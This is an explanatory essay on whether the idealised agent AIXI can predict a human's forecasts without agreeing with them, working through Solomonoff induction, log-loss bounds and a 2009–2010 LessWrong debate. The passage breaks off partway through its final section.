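# Can AIXI predict what a human will predict without agreeing?

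## What is AIXI, and what was said about its predicting a human?

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical model of an ideal agent. It predicts its observations by weighing every hypothesis a computer program can express, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can carry out the full calculation, but theorists use the model as a definition of perfect learning and acting.

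In 2010, two commenters on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision theory, disagreed about whether AIXI can agree with a human whose predictions it can predict. One wrote that AIXI's ability to predict a human's predictions "does not mean that AIXI can agree with those predictions." The other replied that "AIXI will be predicting precisely as that human does" even in the extreme case where that human is its only hypothesis. Whether these remarks contradict each other depends on what it means for a human to be among AIXI's hypotheses and what counts as agreeing, which neither commenter explained.

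### The thread of 2010

Both remarks appear under Wei Dai's 2010 post *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, in which he asked why human beings can do philosophy at all. He argued that there was no evolutionary reason for foragers and farmers to have this ability, yet people went from having no concept of probability to expected value, then to subjective probability, and recently to doubts about the whole approach. The question mattered to him because he thought the builders of a safe artificial intelligence would have to either solve most of the open problems in philosophy or work out how people do philosophy and program that. He contrasted humans with an agent that is highly intelligent but, on his account, incapable of philosophy. It maximises expected utility, updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule, and starts with a universal prior, which spreads belief over everything a Turing machine (an idealised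 computer) can generate. He wrote that such an agent "would not be able to realize that the prior is wrong."

AIXI is an agent of this kind, with total reward as its utility. One commenter asked what it could mean for a Bayesian agent to realise that its prior is wrong, when the prior itself fixes how the agent's beliefs change. Another answered that a prior is wrong if it gives zero weight to the true state of the world, and gave the example of a universe containing a black box that solves a problem no program can solve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, whom the replies address by name, objected that AIXI's predictions about the box would be just as good as any the human could make, because "the human is in there somewhere." He suggested thinking of AIXI as holding "all computable ways of predicting the universe" rather than all computable models of the universe, as his opponents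 did.

One commenter objected to that suggestion because there are many incorrect predictors as well, and asked how AIXI could verify the human's predictions before adopting them, but then withdrew the objection as mistaken. Another comment described the agent as "screwed forever" in an uncomputable universe. Its writer later struck out nearly all of it, reasoning that the prior ranges over algorithms that generate sensory input, not algorithms that define universes.

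Wei Dai still disagreed, arguing that a human can write a forecast in symbols while AIXI has to use numerals. For example, the human can set the probability that the next bit is 1 to the i-th bit of BB(100), an enormous number with a very short name, and so do better than a predictor that cannot work with the name. The reply was that Turing machines can represent humans and AIXI includes every halting Turing machine, so AIXI already includes any method a human might use to predict better. The two remarks about predicting and agreeing come from this part of the argument, and judging them requires technical background that the commenters assumed.

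### Programs as hypotheses

Ray Solomonoff published the theory of prediction behind AIXI in 1964. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, present it as a compromise between Epicurus, who held that one should keep every theory consistent with the observations, and William of Ockham, who advised discarding all but the simplest. Solomonoff's method keeps every consistent theory and gives the simpler ones more weight. Rathmanner and Hutter also argue that one can recast any problem of inductive inference as predicting how a sequence continues, which is why the theory can treat all data as one long string of bits.

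A hypothesis, in this setting, is a program that assigns a probability ν(x) to every finite string x. Its forecast for the next bit follows by division: the probability it gives to a 1 after x is ν(x1)/ν(x). A program for the strictly alternating sequence 010101… gives probability 1 to every beginning of that sequence and 0 to every other string. A program for a fair coin gives 2^(-n) to each string of n bits. (Some programs fall silent partway and leave their probabilities short of a total of 1. The theory allows for them, and they do not affect anything here.)

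Each hypothesis ν has a prior weight w_ν, its share of belief before any data. The weight is 2^(-ℓ), where ℓ is the length in bits of the shortest program for the hypothesis. One way to motivate this choice is that 2^(-ℓ) is the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. Each additional bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis whose program is ten bits longer than another's starts with 1/1024 of the other's weight. The theory uses a code in which no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from summing to more than 1.

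The length of a program depends on the universal machine that runs it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) explains why this has a limited effect on prediction. Changing the machine changes the length of the shortest program for any string by at most a constant. On any sequence that a program can generate with certainty, the number of wrong predictions under the universal prior is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest such program. The choice of machine therefore adds at most a constant number of errors, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that the constant is small.

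The universal mixture ξ is the weighted average of all the hypotheses:

ξ(x) = Σ w_ν ν(x)

The sum runs over every ν in the class. When the data x have come in, Bayes's rule turns each prior weight into a posterior weight:

w_ν(x) = w_ν ν(x) / ξ(x)

A hypothesis gains weight if it gave the data a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave a lower probability. The mixture's next forecast is the average of the hypotheses' forecasts under the new weights. This method of forecasting a sequence is called Solomonoff induction.

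Bayes's rule doesn't revise the class of hypotheses. It multiplies, so a hypothesis that starts at zero probability stays there whatever happens. Rathmanner and Hutter compare Bayesian reasoning to deductive logic, with the prior as the axioms, Bayes's rule as the rule of inference, and the posterior as the theorems. The comparison helps explain why many readers found Wei Dai's claim plausible. An agent of this type redistributes belief among the possibilities it started with, without questioning them, much as a mathematician derives theorems from axioms without questioning the axioms.

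### One update, worked through

Suppose a class contains only two hypotheses about a coin. The first is that the coin is fair, with probability 1/2 of heads, and the second is that it is biased, with probability 3/4 of heads. If the program for the biased coin is two bits longer, its weight is a quarter of the fair coin's. Normalized to sum to 1, the weights are 0.8 for the fair coin and 0.2 for the biased one.

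Before the first toss, the mixture's probability for heads is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55. If the coin lands heads, the weight of the fair-coin hypothesis falls to 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.55, about 0.73, and the weight of the biased-coin hypothesis rises to 0.2 × 0.75 / 0.55, about 0.27. The table continues this calculation through four heads and a tail.

| Tosses so far | Weight of "fair" | Weight of "biased" | Mixture's forecast of heads |
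|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| H | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| HHHH | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| HHHHT | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.60 |

The mixture's forecasts, in the last column, all differ from those of both hypotheses. Computing the mixture requires first computing the biased-coin hypothesis's forecast, which is 0.75 at every toss. The mixture's own forecast stays below 0.75 as long as the other hypothesis has any weight. So even in this example, with two coins and no human, a forecaster can know another's forecast exactly and give a different one.

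Log loss scores a forecaster by the penalty log2(1/p), in bits, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what then happened. The penalty is zero if p was 1, one bit if p was 1/2, and infinite if p was 0. Because the probabilities of successive tosses multiply, their log losses add up. Over the five tosses in the table, the fair-coin hypothesis has a log loss of 5 bits, the biased-coin hypothesis about 3.66, and the mixture about 4.61. The mixture did worse than the better of its two hypotheses by a little under one bit. Its prior weights limit how far behind it can ever fall, and any claim that a human could out-predict AIXI has to account for that limit.

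### From forecasts to actions

AIXI extends Solomonoff induction to an agent that acts as well as predicts. Rathmanner and Hutter describe it as the combination of optimal inductive inference with decision theory. In each cycle k, the agent takes an action a_k and then receives a percept e_k, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward r_k. Each hypothesis is now a program that assigns probabilities to percepts given any series of actions. The weights and the mixture work as before.

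AIXI chooses the action from which it expects the most reward in total up to some final cycle m, on the understanding that it will go on choosing in the same way later. In symbols:

a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{e_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_k + … + r_m) · ξ(e_1…e_m | a_1…a_m)

The formula is easiest to read from the right. For each complete possible future, it multiplies the total reward by the probability the mixture gives to that future. It then works backwards from the last cycle to the present, summing over percepts, which the agent does not control, and taking the maximum over actions, which it does. Sums and maxima alternate because the agent receives each percept before it chooses its next action.

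Suppose that before each toss of the coin the agent can either bet on heads, for a reward of 1 if heads comes up and 0 otherwise, or decline and receive a certain 0.6. It sees the toss in either case and cannot influence it, so planning ahead makes no difference. With the two-hypothesis mixture, the agent declines at first, because 0.55 is less than 0.6, and starts betting by the time it has seen four heads, when its forecast has reached 0.64. An agent with only the biased-coin hypothesis would have bet from the first toss. Agents with different forecasts choose differently only when their forecasts fall on opposite sides of a threshold like 0.6, so agreement in prediction and agreement in choice need separate treatment.

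### What no program can compute

The sums take a minute with two hypotheses, but no program can do them with all the hypotheses. To find ξ(x), one would have to know which programs will eventually produce output that begins with x, and some programs run for a very long time before they produce anything. A computer could run all programs in parallel and add each one's weight when it produces such output. The running total would climb towards ξ(x), but in general no one could tell how much was still to be added. Rathmanner and Hutter therefore treat Solomonoff induction as a gold standard for practical methods to approximate. Because AIXI is also incomputable, it is not one of its own hypotheses, which are all programs.

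The obstacle is an instance of the halting problem, the problem of telling for any given program whether it ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program solves it. If one did, a programmer could write a second program that runs the first on the second program's own text and does the opposite of the answer, running forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". The first program would then be wrong about the second. A halting oracle is a device that gives the correct answer for every program, so no program can fully imitate it. The black box in the LessWrong thread was a halting oracle, which raises the question of whether AIXI could ever come to believe in something that none of its hypotheses can describe.

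The Busy Beaver function, BB(n), gives a numerical example of the same obstacle. It is the largest number of 1s that a Turing machine with n states can leave on an initially blank tape before halting. Its first five values are 1, 4, 6, 13 and 4,098. The function eventually outgrows every function that a program can compute, because a program that could compute an upper limit on its values could also be used to solve the halting problem.

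Any single value of BB is computable, however, because it is a fixed whole number and some program prints it. A commenter made this point against Wei Dai's use of BB(100), and Dai conceded it and switched to BB(2^100). That number is also computable, but Dai argued that the only computable way to represent it is to supply a machine with 2^100 states, so the universal prior gives it a tiny weight. A human can refer to it in a few symbols and take it seriously as a candidate. He thought a human could use this difference to win bets.

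### The human as predictor and the human as part of the world

Yudkowsky wrote "in there somewhere" without specifying where. There are two places in AIXI's class of hypotheses where a human could be, and they have different consequences.

The first is the human as predictor, a hypothesis written ν_H whose probabilities for the next observation are the ones the human would give. For ν_H to exist, some program must be able to reproduce the human's forecasting. Participants in the thread mostly granted this, and one listed as a premise that a human brain implements a computable algorithm. The human must also have a probability for every possible next observation after every possible history. Real people supply far fewer probabilities than that, so ν_H is an idealised forecaster based on a person.

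In the second, the human is part of the world. The hypothesis describes an environment that includes a human, whose opinions are events in that environment, and it predicts what the human says and does along with everything else AIXI may observe.

Suppose a forecaster announces an 80 percent chance of rain tomorrow. The predictor ν_H then gives rain a probability of 0.8. Another hypothesis, which models the forecaster as part of the world, might have given the announcement a probability of 0.99 and still give rain only 0.3, because it also models the clouds. The weight of ν_H relative to this hypothesis is multiplied by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, if it rains, and by 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, if it stays dry. The second hypothesis has already received credit for predicting the announcement before the weather is observed, whether or not the forecast is any good.

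The thread contains a short dispute in which each side used a different one of the two senses. One commenter reasoned that a Solomonoff agent computes the posterior probability of every algorithm, including the one the human implements, so if the evidence favours that algorithm, the agent will draw the human's conclusion. Another objected that this argument had "lost a level of indirection". Computing an algorithm's output is different from believing it, and the agent will correctly predict what the human will say while holding that the human is mistaken. The reply was that no such level is necessary, because the agent's forecasts are a weighted mixture of the outputs of all Turing machines. AIXI's class contains both the kind of program the objector had in mind, which models a speaker, and the kind the others had in mind, which outputs the speaker's forecasts as its own.

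The two kinds of program differ in how they use the human's output. In ν_H, the human's number is the probability of the next observation. In the other kind, the human's number is part of the text of an observation, and the program assigns its own probability to that text and to whatever comes after it. The formula for ξ does not mark this difference. Every term in the sum is a ν with a weight, and Rathmanner and Hutter treat "model", "environment" and "hypothesis" as names for one concept. The full class contains both kinds of program, and the data determine how much weight each gets.

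## If the human's forecasts are among AIXI's hypotheses, can the human out-predict it?

A human whose forecasts follow a computable rule can out-predict AIXI, but by at most a fixed total amount of log loss, however long the contest lasts. That limit depends on how many bits it takes to describe the human. This is the mathematics behind Yudkowsky's remark that "the human is in there somewhere". He had made the argument a year before the LessWrong thread, on a mailing list called One Logic.

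### The exchange of 2009

Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, argued on that list that no probability distribution can be truly universal. For any distribution P over the whole numbers, we can choose a tiny probability that is quick to write down, then describe a number as "the smallest number to which P gives less than that probability". This description is short, so a distribution that favours things with short descriptions ought to give the number a reasonable probability, but by construction P does not. Dai also objected that Solomonoff's distribution assumes a computable universe, which he saw no reason to do.

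Yudkowsky replied that the distribution requires no such assumption. It is meant to do as well as any computable probability distribution over the universe. People may reason about uncomputable things, but if their reasoning is itself a computation, he wrote, "then your ratiocinations appear somewhere in Solomonoff induction." Dai at first agreed that a computable human could not beat the universal distribution at prediction, and that coming to believe in uncomputable physics would not seem to help. Within two weeks he posted a counterexample to the list.

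### How a forecaster becomes a hypothesis

In *Universal Prediction*, Sterkenburg (2018) defines a prediction method as a function from every finite sequence of past data to probabilities for the next symbol. The definition doesn't include the forecaster's beliefs about the world. Multiplying a method's successive forecasts turns it into a hypothesis of the kind AIXI uses.

Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.7 on the first day. For the second day she gives 0.8 if the first was wet and 0.4 if it was dry. Two wet days then have probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and wet followed by dry has 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Dry followed by wet has 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, and two dry days have 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The four numbers add up to 1. Continuing in this way gives ν_H(x) for every string x, and if a program can compute the forecasts, a program can compute their products. A computable rule from histories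 to probabilities is therefore a member of the class, whatever reasoning lies behind it. The forecaster may believe in halting oracles and arrive at her 0.7 because of that belief, but only the 0.7 enters ν_H. (AIXI's history also includes its own actions. The human's forecasts then have to take those actions into account, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.)

A human forecaster doesn't have to be perfectly accurate to remain in AIXI's mixture, because a hypothesis drops out only if it gave probability 0 to something that then happened. If she gave rain a probability of 0.7 and the day stayed dry, her running product is multiplied by 0.3, and she keeps whatever weight that leaves her. Some participants in the 2010 thread misunderstood this, which gave them another reason to think the class would exclude the human. One wrote that AIXI includes only prediction models that are "100% accurate",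 which no human is. Another asked whether the universal prior counts only functions that output the sensory data exactly.

The mistake is understandable because theorists often define Solomonoff's distribution in a second way, as the probability that a universal machine fed random bits produces output beginning with x. Under this definition, a program does count only if its output matches the data exactly. Sterkenburg discusses a theorem that the two definitions give the same distributions. Under the second, a fallible forecaster appears as a program with two parts, a description of the forecaster followed by a code that specifies which of the possible outcomes occurred. The code's length is roughly log2(1/ν_H(x)) bits, which is the forecaster's total log loss, so better forecasts allow a shorter code.

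### Deriving the bound

The mixture's probability for any data x is a sum in which no term is negative. One of the terms is w_H ν_H(x), the human's prior weight times the human's probability for the data. Leaving out all the others can't make the sum larger, so

ξ(x) ≥ w_H ν_H(x)

This is dominance. Taking the reciprocal of each side, which reverses the inequality, and then the logarithm gives

log2(1/ξ(x)) ≤ log2(1/ν_H(x)) + log2(1/w_H)

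The left side is the mixture's total log loss on x, since log losses add up. The first term on the right is the human's total. The mixture's total therefore exceeds the human's by at most log2(1/w_H) bits. If the shortest program for the human's forecasting is ℓ bits long, then w_H is 2^(-ℓ) and the excess is at most ℓ bits. Sterkenburg gives the same short proof for a mixture over any weighted pool of predictors. Yudkowsky had correctly sketched the proof in two sentences on the mailing list, with the proviso "unless I've missed something".

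Bayes's rule gives the mixture's exact excess loss as well as its limit. The human's posterior weight is w_H ν_H(x)/ξ(x), so ν_H(x)/ξ(x) is the ratio of the posterior weight to the prior weight, and the excess loss in bits is the number of times the human's weight has doubled. In the earlier example with two coins, the weight of the biased-coin hypothesis rose from 0.20 to 0.39 over five tosses, which is almost one doubling, and the mixture's loss was almost one bit more than that hypothesis's. No weight can rise above 1, so if the human's weight starts at 2^(-100), it can double at most 100 times. By the time it has doubled nearly that many times, the human has most of the mixture's weight, and AIXI's forecasts have moved most of the way to the human's.

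Over a million forecasts, a human with a prior weight of 2^(-100) can beat AIXI by at most 100 bits in total, or 0.0001 bits per forecast on average. A forecaster would fall behind at about that rate by giving each actual outcome a probability of 0.79994 when the human gave it 0.8. But the limit applies to the total, so AIXI could lose all 100 bits in the first few hundred forecasts and match the human from then on.

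### Sequences that no program generates

Unlike the better-known guarantees, the log loss bound was derived without assuming anything about where the data came from. Rathmanner and Hutter report that the universal mixture's forecasts converge to the true probabilities, with probability 1, if the data come from a computable distribution. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* shows that a predictor based on the mixture has an expected loss close to that of one based on the true distribution, as long as the true distribution is in the mixture's class. If a halting oracle produces the data, these theorems may not apply, but the log loss bound still does.

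In his counterexample of June 2009, Dai imagined a being with access to a hypercomputer, a machine that can compute what no program can. At each step the being works out which bit has the higher probability under the universal predictor and produces the other one, so the universal predictor's guess is always wrong. Dai compared the universal predictor with a trivial program that always predicts 0, which is right whenever the universal predictor gave 1 the higher probability. He argued that this must happen infinitely often, so if the score is the number of correct guesses, the trivial program wins by an unlimited margin.

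Yudkowsky answered that the proofs concern accumulated log loss, and that on such a sequence the universal predictor's probabilities would approach 50 percent. The bound supports this. The mixture gives each actual bit a probability of at most 1/2, so it loses at least one bit per step. The fair-coin hypothesis loses exactly one bit per step, and the mixture's total loss can exceed that hypothesis's total by at most a constant. The mixture's total loss beyond one bit per step is therefore finite, so its forecasts must approach 1/2.

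By the same reasoning, no other program can finish more than a constant number of bits ahead of the mixture, so none can do appreciably better on this sequence than tossing a coin. This also means that 0s make up half of the sequence in the long run, since otherwise a program that gave the more common symbol a higher probability would keep gaining on the mixture. The program that always predicts 0 is therefore right about half the time, while the universal predictor's best guess is always wrong, even though nobody could have computed better probabilities.

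Dai pointed out that other theorems in the field limit the number of errors. Yudkowsky thought this reflected badly on those theorems, unless one assumes an adversary more intelligent than the predictor. Log loss is the better score for comparing forecasts, since counting correct guesses gives the same credit to a probability of 0.5001 as to one of 0.99. Someone who has to act on the guess may still care about the count, and Dai then looked for bets that a human would win.

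### What the human has to be like

The bound applies only if ν_H exists. Dai asked in 2009 what would happen if a human could augment himself with uncomputable physics and "start thinking uncomputable thoughts". If no program could reproduce that person's forecasts, the mixture would contain no term for him and he might out-predict it without limit. Consulting a halting oracle would not be enough if AIXI saw the same answers, because they would be part of the shared history and a program could still express the rule for using them.

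Sterkenburg's predictors use only the symbols revealed so far, and the human has to do the same. If she checks a barometer that AIXI cannot observe, she may beat it indefinitely, because her forecasts are not a function of AIXI's history. But the program for ν_H can contain what she knew before the contest began, though this makes the program longer and its weight smaller.

The bound also requires the human's probabilities to be coherent. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.9 to rain and 0.9 to no rain every day. Her log loss is about 0.15 bits a day whatever the weather. If the weather behaves like a fair coin, no forecaster whose probabilities sum to one can expect to lose less than one bit a day, so AIXI would on average fall further behind her each day. The bound does not cover her because the products of her daily probabilities do not form a probability distribution over weather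 sequences. It also does not cover forecasts that no program can convert to numerals, the possibility Dai pursued.

In a contest of realistic duration, the length of the program for ν_H matters more than any of this. Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest program that reproduces a person's forecasts is 10^15 bits long. The bound then allows AIXI to finish 10^15 bits behind that person. Someone who gives a chance of rain every day for 80 years makes about 29,000 forecasts. Even if they said 50% every day, they would finish only about 29,000 bits behind a perfect forecaster, far less than the bound allows. At one forecast per second, the allowed gap would take about three billion years to fall to an average of 0.01 bits per forecast.

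AIXI may do much better than that, because the bound holds for every hypothesis. If a program of, say, 5,000 bits captures most of what the person knows about rain, AIXI's total loss exceeds that program's by at most 5,000 bits. The human keeps an advantage only to the extent that no short program captures her skill and AIXI has not yet learned the rest from the data. On a short stream of data, she may well out-predict AIXI. Yudkowsky left out the bound's constant term when he wrote in 2010 that AIXI's predictions would be "just as good" as any the human could make.

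### Strategies or worlds

Sterkenburg works out in detail the distinction Yudkowsky drew between ways of predicting the universe and models of it. On what he calls the classical Bayesian interpretation, each hypothesis is a possible source of the data, and its weight is a degree of belief that it is the true source. Good forecasts then follow if the true source is in the class, so anyone who relies on the theorem is assuming that it is. On the alternative interpretation, the hypotheses are competing prediction strategies that gain weight by forecasting well, and nobody has to believe that any of them describes the source.

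He illustrates this with a pool of predictors that each model the data as tosses of a coin with some fixed bias. If each symbol depends on the one before it, every predictor in the pool is wrong about the source. The one whose bias matches the long-run frequency may still forecast quite well, and the mixture will do almost as well as that predictor.

The formulas are the same whether ν_H is read as a world or as a strategy, but the argument about the human is easier to accept if it is read as a strategy. Few people would give any credence to a world that generates its data with exactly the probabilities one particular person would announce. A strategy is just the person's way of forecasting, and it deserves weight if it works. Solomonoff had this reading available from the start. Sterkenburg quotes him describing one of his 1964 proposals as a weighted mean of the evaluations given by "all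 possible probability evaluation methods".

The second reading also attracts Sterkenburg because it suggests that the mixture is universally optimal, though he ends by rejecting that claim. Nature may produce uncomputable data, but plausibly we can predict only by computable methods. If the pool contained every possible method, the mixture would never be more than a constant behind any of them. Sterkenburg's objection uses an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Given any computable predictor, one can write a program that always outputs whichever bit the predictor gives the lower probability. The predictor never learns the resulting sequence, even though it is computable. A predictor that can learn every computable sequence must therefore be uncomputable, as the universal mixture is. If one then admits equally uncomputable methods to the pool, Putnam's construction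 applies to them too and yields a method that the mixture cannot match. Sterkenburg shows that moving to still higher levels of uncomputability doesn't help.

This refutes the claim that AIXI predicts as well as every possible method, including methods as uncomputable as its own. It does not affect the bound for a computable human, which only requires ν_H to be in the class. Abram Demski, another participant in the One Logic discussion, had made the related point in 2009 that other uncomputable distributions dominate Solomonoff's, so keeping up with every program is not enough to make Solomonoff's the best choice.

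### Versions that a computer can run

Putnam's construction causes more trouble for anyone who wants to use the guarantee in practice. Critics of Solomonoff induction often object that its prior depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine. Defenders answer that priors based on different machines almost surely come to agree as data accumulate. Another common objection is that nobody can compute the prior, and defenders answer that a computable approximation will do.

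Defenders cannot have both a guarantee of eventual agreement and a method that someone could run. Every computable approximation gives probability zero to at least one computable infinite sequence, the one that Putnam's construction produces against it. If two approximations rule out different sequences, the theorem about eventual agreement no longer covers them, and at least one of them must give positive probability to further shared data driving them towards maximal disagreement.

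A human has a much better chance of out-predicting such an approximation than of out-predicting AIXI. The approximation loses at least one bit per step on the sequence constructed against it, while another computable forecaster may give that sequence a high probability from the beginning and lose almost nothing. To do this in general, the forecaster needs enough computing power to work out what the approximation will predict, so a human could out-predict it in principle but is unlikely to in practice.

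In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) calculate how much approximation weakens the guarantee. They consider a predictor whose expected log loss is at most η bits above the mixture's when the data are drawn from the mixture. If the data instead come from one hypothesis with prior weight w, the predictor's expected excess loss relative to that hypothesis can be of the order of log2(1/w) + η/w. If w is 2^(-100) and η is 0.001 bits, the second term is about 10^27 bits.

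Li and Teng prove that this term is unavoidable by constructing a predictor that copies the mixture except after one rare opening sequence, where it predicts 50/50 for a very long time. The mixture gives that opening so little probability that the lapse adds almost no error on average. But if a hypothesis predicts the opening with certainty, data drawn from it always trigger the lapse. When Li and Teng average over all hypotheses in proportion to their weights, the extra error is only of the order of η. An approximation can therefore do well on typical data and still predict much worse than a forecaster who takes a great many bits to describe, and a particular human is likely to be such a forecaster.

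### Predicting as well without agreeing

The bound for exact AIXI limits how far it can fall behind the human, but not how far it can pull ahead. It also does not require the two to give similar forecasts, and even a limit in both directions would not. Sterkenburg notes that universal mixtures based on different machines stay within a constant of each other in total log loss on every sequence, yet he proves that on some sequences their forecasts never converge. This is possible because gains and losses can keep cancelling out.

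Suppose AIXI gives rain a probability of 0.3 every day, while a human whose forecasts have a prior weight of 2^(-100) gives it 0.8. AIXI's log loss is about 1.4 bits higher than the human's on each wet day and about 1.8 bits lower on each dry day. If it rained every day from the start, the disagreement could last no more than 70 days, because by then AIXI's total loss would exceed the human's by almost 100 bits, the most the bound allows. If it rains on half of the days, AIXI's loss is about 0.2 bits a day lower on average, and the bound allows the disagreement to continue forever.

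## What follows if one human is the only hypothesis?

If one human forecaster is the only hypothesis in the class, AIXI's forecasts will always be the same as that human's, as the reply in the 2010 thread correctly said. But this is true whether the forecaster is good or bad, which limits what we can learn from it about AIXI as Hutter defined it, with every program in its class.

### The argument in four steps

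The reply was a single sentence, without a proof. Filled in, the argument runs as follows.

1. The class contains one hypothesis, ν_H, which gives each possible next observation the probability the human would give it. There is nothing else to believe, so w_H = 1.
2. The mixture is a weighted sum over the class. With one term and a weight of 1, the sum is ξ(x) = ν_H(x) for every string x.
3. The mixture's forecast of a 1 after the history x is ξ(x1)/ξ(x). By step 2 this equals ν_H(x1)/ν_H(x), which is the human's forecast.
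4. Bayes's rule gives a posterior weight of w_H ν_H(x)/ξ(x), which is again 1. The data leave the weight where it was, so the forecasts still coincide after the next observation and after every later one.

The weight in step 1 doesn't have to be 1. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) allows prior weights that sum to less than 1. If the only hypothesis has a weight of 0.3, the 0.3 appears in both the numerator and the denominator in step 3 and cancels.

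Rathmanner and Hutter mention the same fact in a poker example. A player is certain that her opponent holds one particular hand, so every other hand has weight 0 and her mixture becomes the distribution for that hand. If she has three aces and is certain that he has four diamonds with one card to come, she gives herself about a 3/4 chance of winning, because about a quarter of the remaining cards would complete his flush. They add that a hypothesis with weight 0 contributes nothing and could be dropped. A class with only one hypothesis therefore gives the same forecasts as a large class with all the weight on that hypothesis.

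The four steps establish an identity from the definition of the mixture and Bayes's rule, without assuming anything about where the data come from or how good the human is at forecasting. If we replace ν_H with a program that gives rain a probability of 0.9 every day, AIXI agrees with that program just as completely. Its agreement with the human is therefore no evidence that her forecasts are good, because AIXI had no other hypothesis to compare them with.

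Results about learning also require the class to contain the true source of the data. Rathmanner and Hutter recommend the smallest class that does, because each unnecessary hypothesis takes weight from the others and loosens the bound on errors. The class {ν_H} is as small as possible, since it has only one hypothesis. If the human's probabilities are the true ones, the bound on AIXI's error is ln(1/1) = 0. Otherwise, the theorem doesn't apply, and AIXI makes the same mistakes as the human.

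A human who makes errors at first may stop making them, because ν_H is a rule from histories to forecasts and the rule can include learning. Suppose she follows Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a 1 the probability (s + 1)/(n + 2) after n observations of which s were 1s. She starts at 0.5, moves to 0.2 after three zeros and to about 0.08 after ten. If she is the only hypothesis in AIXI's class, AIXI's forecasts change with the history exactly as hers would. Its weight on her stays at 1 throughout, so it can never correct the way she learns.

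The exception to "for ever" is when the human gave probability 0 to something that then happens. In that case ξ(x) is 0 and step 4 divides by zero. In a larger class, the weight would shift to the hypotheses that had allowed for the event. In a class of one, no other hypothesis remains, so the theory gives no forecast from then on. The poker player is in the same position when her opponent turns over a hand she had ruled out.

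### What "in the limit" can mean

The reply begins with "in the limit", which, judging by the rest of the sentence, seems to mean the extreme case of a class with one member. It could also mean that the human's weight approaches 1, or that AIXI has seen a great deal of data. The identity covers neither of these cases, and they lead to different conclusions.

Suppose other hypotheses are present but the human has most of the weight. Let h be the history so far and w_H(h) the human's posterior weight. The posterior weights sum to 1, so the others share 1 − w_H(h). If r is the weighted average of their forecasts of a 1, the mixture's forecast is

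ξ(1|h) = w_H(h) ν_H(1|h) + (1 − w_H(h)) r

Subtracting the human's forecast from both sides gives

ξ(1|h) − ν_H(1|h) = (1 − w_H(h)) (r − ν_H(1|h))

Both r and ν_H(1|h) lie between 0 and 1, so they differ by at most 1. Therefore

|ξ(1|h) − ν_H(1|h)| ≤ 1 − w_H(h)

If AIXI puts 99 percent of its posterior weight on the human, its next forecast is within 0.01 of hers, whatever else the class contains. The gap reaches 0.01 only if she is certain of one outcome and every other hypothesis gives the opposite outcome probability 1.

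This bound applies to a single step, and the next observation may change the weight. Suppose a human assigns probability 0.9 to a 1 at every step, whatever has happened, and the only other hypothesis in the class always assigns 0.5. Her prior weight is 0.99, so the mixture starts at 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.896, which for most purposes is agreement. If the data are then all zeros, each zero divides the odds in her favour by five, because she gave it probability 0.1 and the other hypothesis gave it 0.5. The odds start at 99 to 1 and fall to 19.8, 3.96 and 0.79 to 1 over the first three zeros.

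| Zeros so far | Human's weight | Mixture's forecast of a 1 | Gap from the human's 0.9 | Largest gap the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.896 | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.881 | 0.019 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.819 | 0.081 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.677 | 0.223 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.512 | 0.388 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 1.00 |

With a weight of exactly 1, the forecast would be 0.9 in every row. A weight of 0.99 gives almost the same forecast at the start but a very different one by the tenth observation.

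A higher starting weight only delays this. With a prior weight of 0.999999 on the human, nine zeros in a row give the rival more weight than the human, and with 1 − 2^(-100) it takes 44. The order of the limits therefore matters. For a fixed number of observations, the mixture's forecast approaches 0.9 as the human's prior weight approaches 1. But for any fixed prior weight below 1, the forecast approaches 0.5 as the run of zeros continues. A class containing only the human matches the first limit, so it is a poor guide to the second.

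A long run of data can also bring AIXI to forecast as the human does, even with the full class and a tiny prior weight on her. This happens if her probabilities are the true ones, because the mixture's forecasts converge to the true probabilities when the class contains them. Hutter measures the distance between two forecasts by summing, over the outcomes, the squared differences between the square roots of their probabilities. If the human is right, the expected sum of these distances over all time is at most ln(1/w_H), which is about 69 for a prior weight w_H of 2^(-100). Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5 are about 0.21 apart on this measure, so the expected number of steps on which the human gives 0.9 and AIXI gives 0.5 or less is at most about 330.

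In a small class, the human can gain most of the weight even if her forecasts are wrong. Suppose she always gives a 1 probability 0.9, and the only other hypothesis always gives it 0.5. She gains weight in the long run as long as 1s make up more than about 73 percent of the sequence. If they make up 80 percent, the mixture's forecast converges to 0.9, which is wrong, because neither hypothesis gives 0.8. The full class contains a program that always gives 0.8. It gains about 0.064 bits per step on the human, so even if she starts with ten bits more prior weight, it overtakes her after about 160 observations. Reducing the class to one or two hypotheses removes the more accurate programs that would have overtaken her.

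### A forecaster, or a world with a forecaster in it

In Step 1, "only that human" was taken to mean the human as a predictor. The reply's wording fits this reading, since its writer claimed that AIXI would predict *as* the human does, which is different from predicting her behavior.

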